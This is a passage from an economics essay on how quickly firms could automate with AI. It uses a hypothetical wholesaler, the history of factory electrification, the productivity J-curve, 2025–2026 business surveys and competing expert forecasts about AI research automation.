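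The plan also assumes that robots and installers are available. Suppose 1,000 similar wholesalers want to automate, and specialist installers can start work at 50 of them in the first year, with the number of new starts doubling each year. After four years they will have started at 750 firms, so the last 250 must wait until the fifth year to begin a 14-month project. The software work has no such queue, because copies of the same AI could start at all 1,000 firms in the same week, and each firm has its own sales director to answer questions. When many firms automate at once, a shortage of robots and installers can therefore matter more than the length of any one project.

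### Electric motors in old factories

The economist Paul David made the best-known historical comparison in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and factory productivity grew unusually fast during the 1920s.

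A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. At first many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Builders could then put up cheaper single-storey factories, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and one machine could stop without stopping the others. But an owner whose steam plant still worked had little reason to scrap it, and engineers needed years to learn how to design the new factories. Industries that were growing, and so building new plants anyway, electrified earlier.

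Many firms now add AI agents to a process designed for people, much as those owners used the first large motors. The wholesaler's warehouse resembles the old factory too, because its racks and loose bins suit human hands and will last for decades.

Office work is a less convincing parallel. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that most non-physical work had already moved from paper to computers before ChatGPT. It compares AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines. An office can start using an agent without new wiring or a new building.

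AI can also do some of the work of installing itself, which electric motors couldn't. An agent can read old software, question the sales director and write the replacement. In the wholesaler's plan, this cuts mapping and building from 18 months to four. AI helps much less with installing robots, so electrification is probably a better guide to the pace of automation in warehouses than in offices.

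Even a 40-year transition can consist of many quick ones. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* argues that firms usually adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and that the local gain is then large and quick. It cites work by Fiszbein and colleagues on electrification and by Bartel on computer-controlled machines. If each factory takes one year to convert but the conversions are spread over 30 years, national productivity rises gradually. The transition takes decades because the last factories start so late. The same could happen with AI if automation starts to pay for itself in different years for different wholesalers. Sudden reorganisations like those in Demirer and colleagues' model would then be hard to see in national figures.

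### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm can make it look less productive at first. Suppose the wholesaler's 200 employees produce £10 million of value a year, or £50,000 each. For one year, ten of them record unwritten rules and test the new system, and the firm hires ten temporary staff to do their normal work. The firm now has 210 people producing the same £10 million, so output per person falls by about 5%. The following year, the temporary staff have gone and the firm needs only 160 employees to produce the same value, so output per person is 25% higher than at the start.

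The wholesaler did produce a valuable tested system and a record of its rules in the first year, but the usual statistics don't count either as output. So they understate productivity while firms are making such investments, and later overstate its growth, when the uncounted investments start to raise output. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this pattern for the shape of its graph, in which measured productivity dips before it rises. They estimated that counting the hidden investments that accompany computers and software would put American productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official level.

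*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, using census data from 2017 and 2021 on tens of thousands of American manufacturers. Adopting AI was associated with a short-term fall in productivity of 1.3 percentage points. The estimate grew to around 60 points after a statistical correction for the kinds of firm that adopt AI, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Older firms lost the most, partly because they cut back on established management practices such as monitoring performance. Over a longer period, adopters tended to grow faster than other firms.

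All these firms were using pre-ChatGPT AI, which usually needed specially collected data and specialist staff. An agent that can map a process in two months should make the dip shorter. It might also make the dip deeper, if the firm reorganises in one year instead of five. A dip alone doesn't prove that better results are coming, because a firm that has wasted its money on AI will look the same for the first year or two.

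### Adoption in late 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share that had done so rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026. Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time and found that by October, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 33.5% of those the size of the wholesaler and 21–24% of those with fewer than 50.

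The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". About 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025, and about 30% did in February 2026, after the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, because an executive order now requires the government to call AI "Super Intelligence". Firms may answer the new version differently even if their use of AI hasn't changed.

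Other surveys get much higher figures. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of 2,473 small businesses used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but all of them had taken part in the bank's training programme. Only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Among the owners who used it, 84% reported no change in their workforce as a result, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

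In all these surveys, a firm that once asked a chatbot to improve an advertisement can count the same as one that has rebuilt its order process. The surveys are a reasonable measure of how many firms have tried AI, but they provide very little information about how close any firm is to running without people.

### Profits and productivity

Financial results have changed less than AI use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey, published in August. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of large organisations using AI agents beyond a trial rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%.

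Unsolved problems with software and business practices could explain this gap. A clerk who writes emails in half the time doesn't ship more valves if the orders still wait for a credit check. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6% of respondents whose organisations gained most from AI differed from the rest partly because they had redesigned their workflows instead of inserting AI into existing ones. Accenture, another consultancy, found that changes to processes were lagging behind the introduction of AI, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap*. But both consultancies sell help with redesign, and well-run firms may be better at both redesigning work and making a profit. People may also overestimate how much time AI saves them. Competition can also force firms to pass the benefit to customers. If every wholesaler cuts its costs by 5% and its prices by the same amount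 of money, productivity improves but profits stay the same.

McKinsey's survey suggests that the software bottleneck is already easing. Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Replacing a 20-year-old order system is a much bigger job, but what a firm like the wholesaler tends to lack is small connections between programs.

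Yotzov and colleagues found even smaller effects than McKinsey did. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% in total and to cut employment by 0.7%. They gave these answers in early 2026 at the latest, before the most capable agents were available. Managers have also been poor at predicting job cuts. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents who expected AI to reduce their workforce over the year was about twice the share who later reported that it had.

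American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the growth in that quarter alone as 3.6% at an annual rate, and average growth since late 2019 as 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain all of this improvement, because it began three years before ChatGPT was released. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of just 0.3% in the third quarter. This isn't good evidence that a lack of capable robots is holding manufacturing back, because a single quarter is too short and the rate was +2.2% for durable goods and −1.7% for other goods.

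The first fully automated firms could easily go unnoticed in national figures. If each of the 1,000 wholesalers dismissed all 200 of its employees without losing any sales, 200,000 jobs would disappear, or about 0.15% of US private-sector jobs. Output per hour would rise by roughly the same percentage, which is far less than it normally varies from quarter to quarter.

Slow productivity growth could also be due to either AI that isn't good enough yet or firms that haven't reorganised to use it. Comparing firms with the same AI, as the experiment with 515 startups did, is more informative. For those young firms, at least, not knowing what to change was itself an obstacle.

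### Forecasts that people and organisations will set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They give no date. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

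Kapoor and colleagues don't regard the bottlenecks as fixed. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They think the useful question is whether testing could become faster too, for example through computer simulation or reformed regulation. Some people instead conclude from the slow trials that AI will change little. For the wholesaler, taking the first approach would mean asking which risks the six months of parallel running are meant to catch, and whether replaying orders could catch some of them sooner.

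The best reply is that organisational change has historically moved at the pace of human managers, who have to learn about a technology, hold meetings, hire consultants and wait for reports. An AI that can do all the staff work removes many of these delays, and a new firm may avoid the rest, although the AI-native firms studied so far still employ many people. The reply is weakest where the delay comes from somebody not wanting to make a decision, as in Canada's negotiations over pay rules.

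### Forecasts that depend on AI research

According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it much sooner. Erdil says they differ mainly over a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the methods of AI research and the better AI then improves them further, with roughly the same computers and data. If the loop continues for long enough, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, because he thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify more, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

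Kokotajlo replies that AI companies are already close to fully automating their research. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. That would matter for robots as well as for offices, since a robot that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need a million hours of recordings. Erdil expects modest progress in robotics, with AI controlling robots in simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed by the end of 2027.

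Patel, who hosted the discussion, recently moved towards Kokotajlo's view. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main evidence is mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. He argues that AI research is similar, because a computer can check whether a new method makes training more efficient. AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and doesn't take nights or weekends off, so he estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one.

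Critics doubt that this extra work would produce proportionate progress. Naam, as Noahpinion summarises him, argues that each improvement in AI takes more research than the last, and exponentially more computing power and money. A shortage of chips for experiments, another weak link, may then limit what fifty times as much thinking can achieve. Kapoor and colleagues object that AI is improving much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

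In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a critic, Cindy Wu, adds that somebody must first turn a vague goal into something a computer can measure. Patel answers that good measures of general ability exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Such measures may be enough for AI research, but they are less reassuring for the wholesaler, because the best test of a new discount policy is whether customers are still buying two years later.

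Patel accepts that present AI can't do most office work. He says the newest models can solve mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades, but can't edit his videos. He earlier argued that they learn too poorly on the job to replace employees, and he hasn't withdrawn that argument. He forecasts that automated research will produce new AI without this weakness.

### Whether AI could also remove the waiting

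Some expect AI to clear the remaining obstacles much faster than people could. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the forecast, thinks "a country of geniuses in a data center" is a few years away, according to Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), thinks there is a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI will fully automate AI research or even do every digital task in 2027. Kapoor and colleagues describe an extreme version of this view, in which superintelligence is so powerful that questions about organisations and regulation no longer matter.

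The wholesaler's plan gives an idea of how much such an AI might help. Suppose thinking takes four of its 14 months, and the other ten go on deliveries, safety tests and answers from busy people.

| Improvement | Length of the project |
|---|---|
| None | 14 months |
| Thinking becomes 10 times as fast | 10.4 months |
| Thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast | 10 months |
| The waits become half as long | 9 months |
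| Both of the last two | 5 months |

The third row, where almost unlimited intelligence saves only four months, supports the case for a long delay. But the delay could be shorter if a very capable AI also reduced the waits. It could choose a robot that is in stock, design a test that takes a week instead of a month, or find the one question that the sales director really has to answer. This is plausible, because many waits in ordinary projects result from poor planning. However, the AI can't make the safety assessor available sooner or a year-end arrive early.

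As in Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations, the result depends on the steps that hold everything else up. Nobody has measured how much of a real firm's delay is waiting that better planning couldn't avoid. TSB's migration suggests that this unavoidable waiting is long for a bank with dozens of suppliers, while the game studios built entirely around AI suggest that it can be short for a new firm with five employees.

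### How far apart the dates are

The forecasts concern different events, so they are closer than their dates suggest. Patel's date is for AI that matches the best experts, whereas Erdil's median is for full automation, which has to come later. If Patel is right and the 1,000 wholesalers start automating at the beginning of 2031, installers who double their capacity each year will reach the last firms in 2035. Those firms will finish in 2036, four years before Erdil's median.

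How fast the installers' capacity grows matters at least as much as exactly when AI becomes good enough. If their capacity grew tenfold each year instead of doubling, perhaps because robots did the installing, they would reach the last wholesalers in 2033. If it grew by only 20% a year, they would need nine years to start at all 1,000 firms, and the last firms would finish around 2040 or early 2041. All these dates assume that robot factories keep up with orders and that every owner wants to automate as soon as an installer is free.
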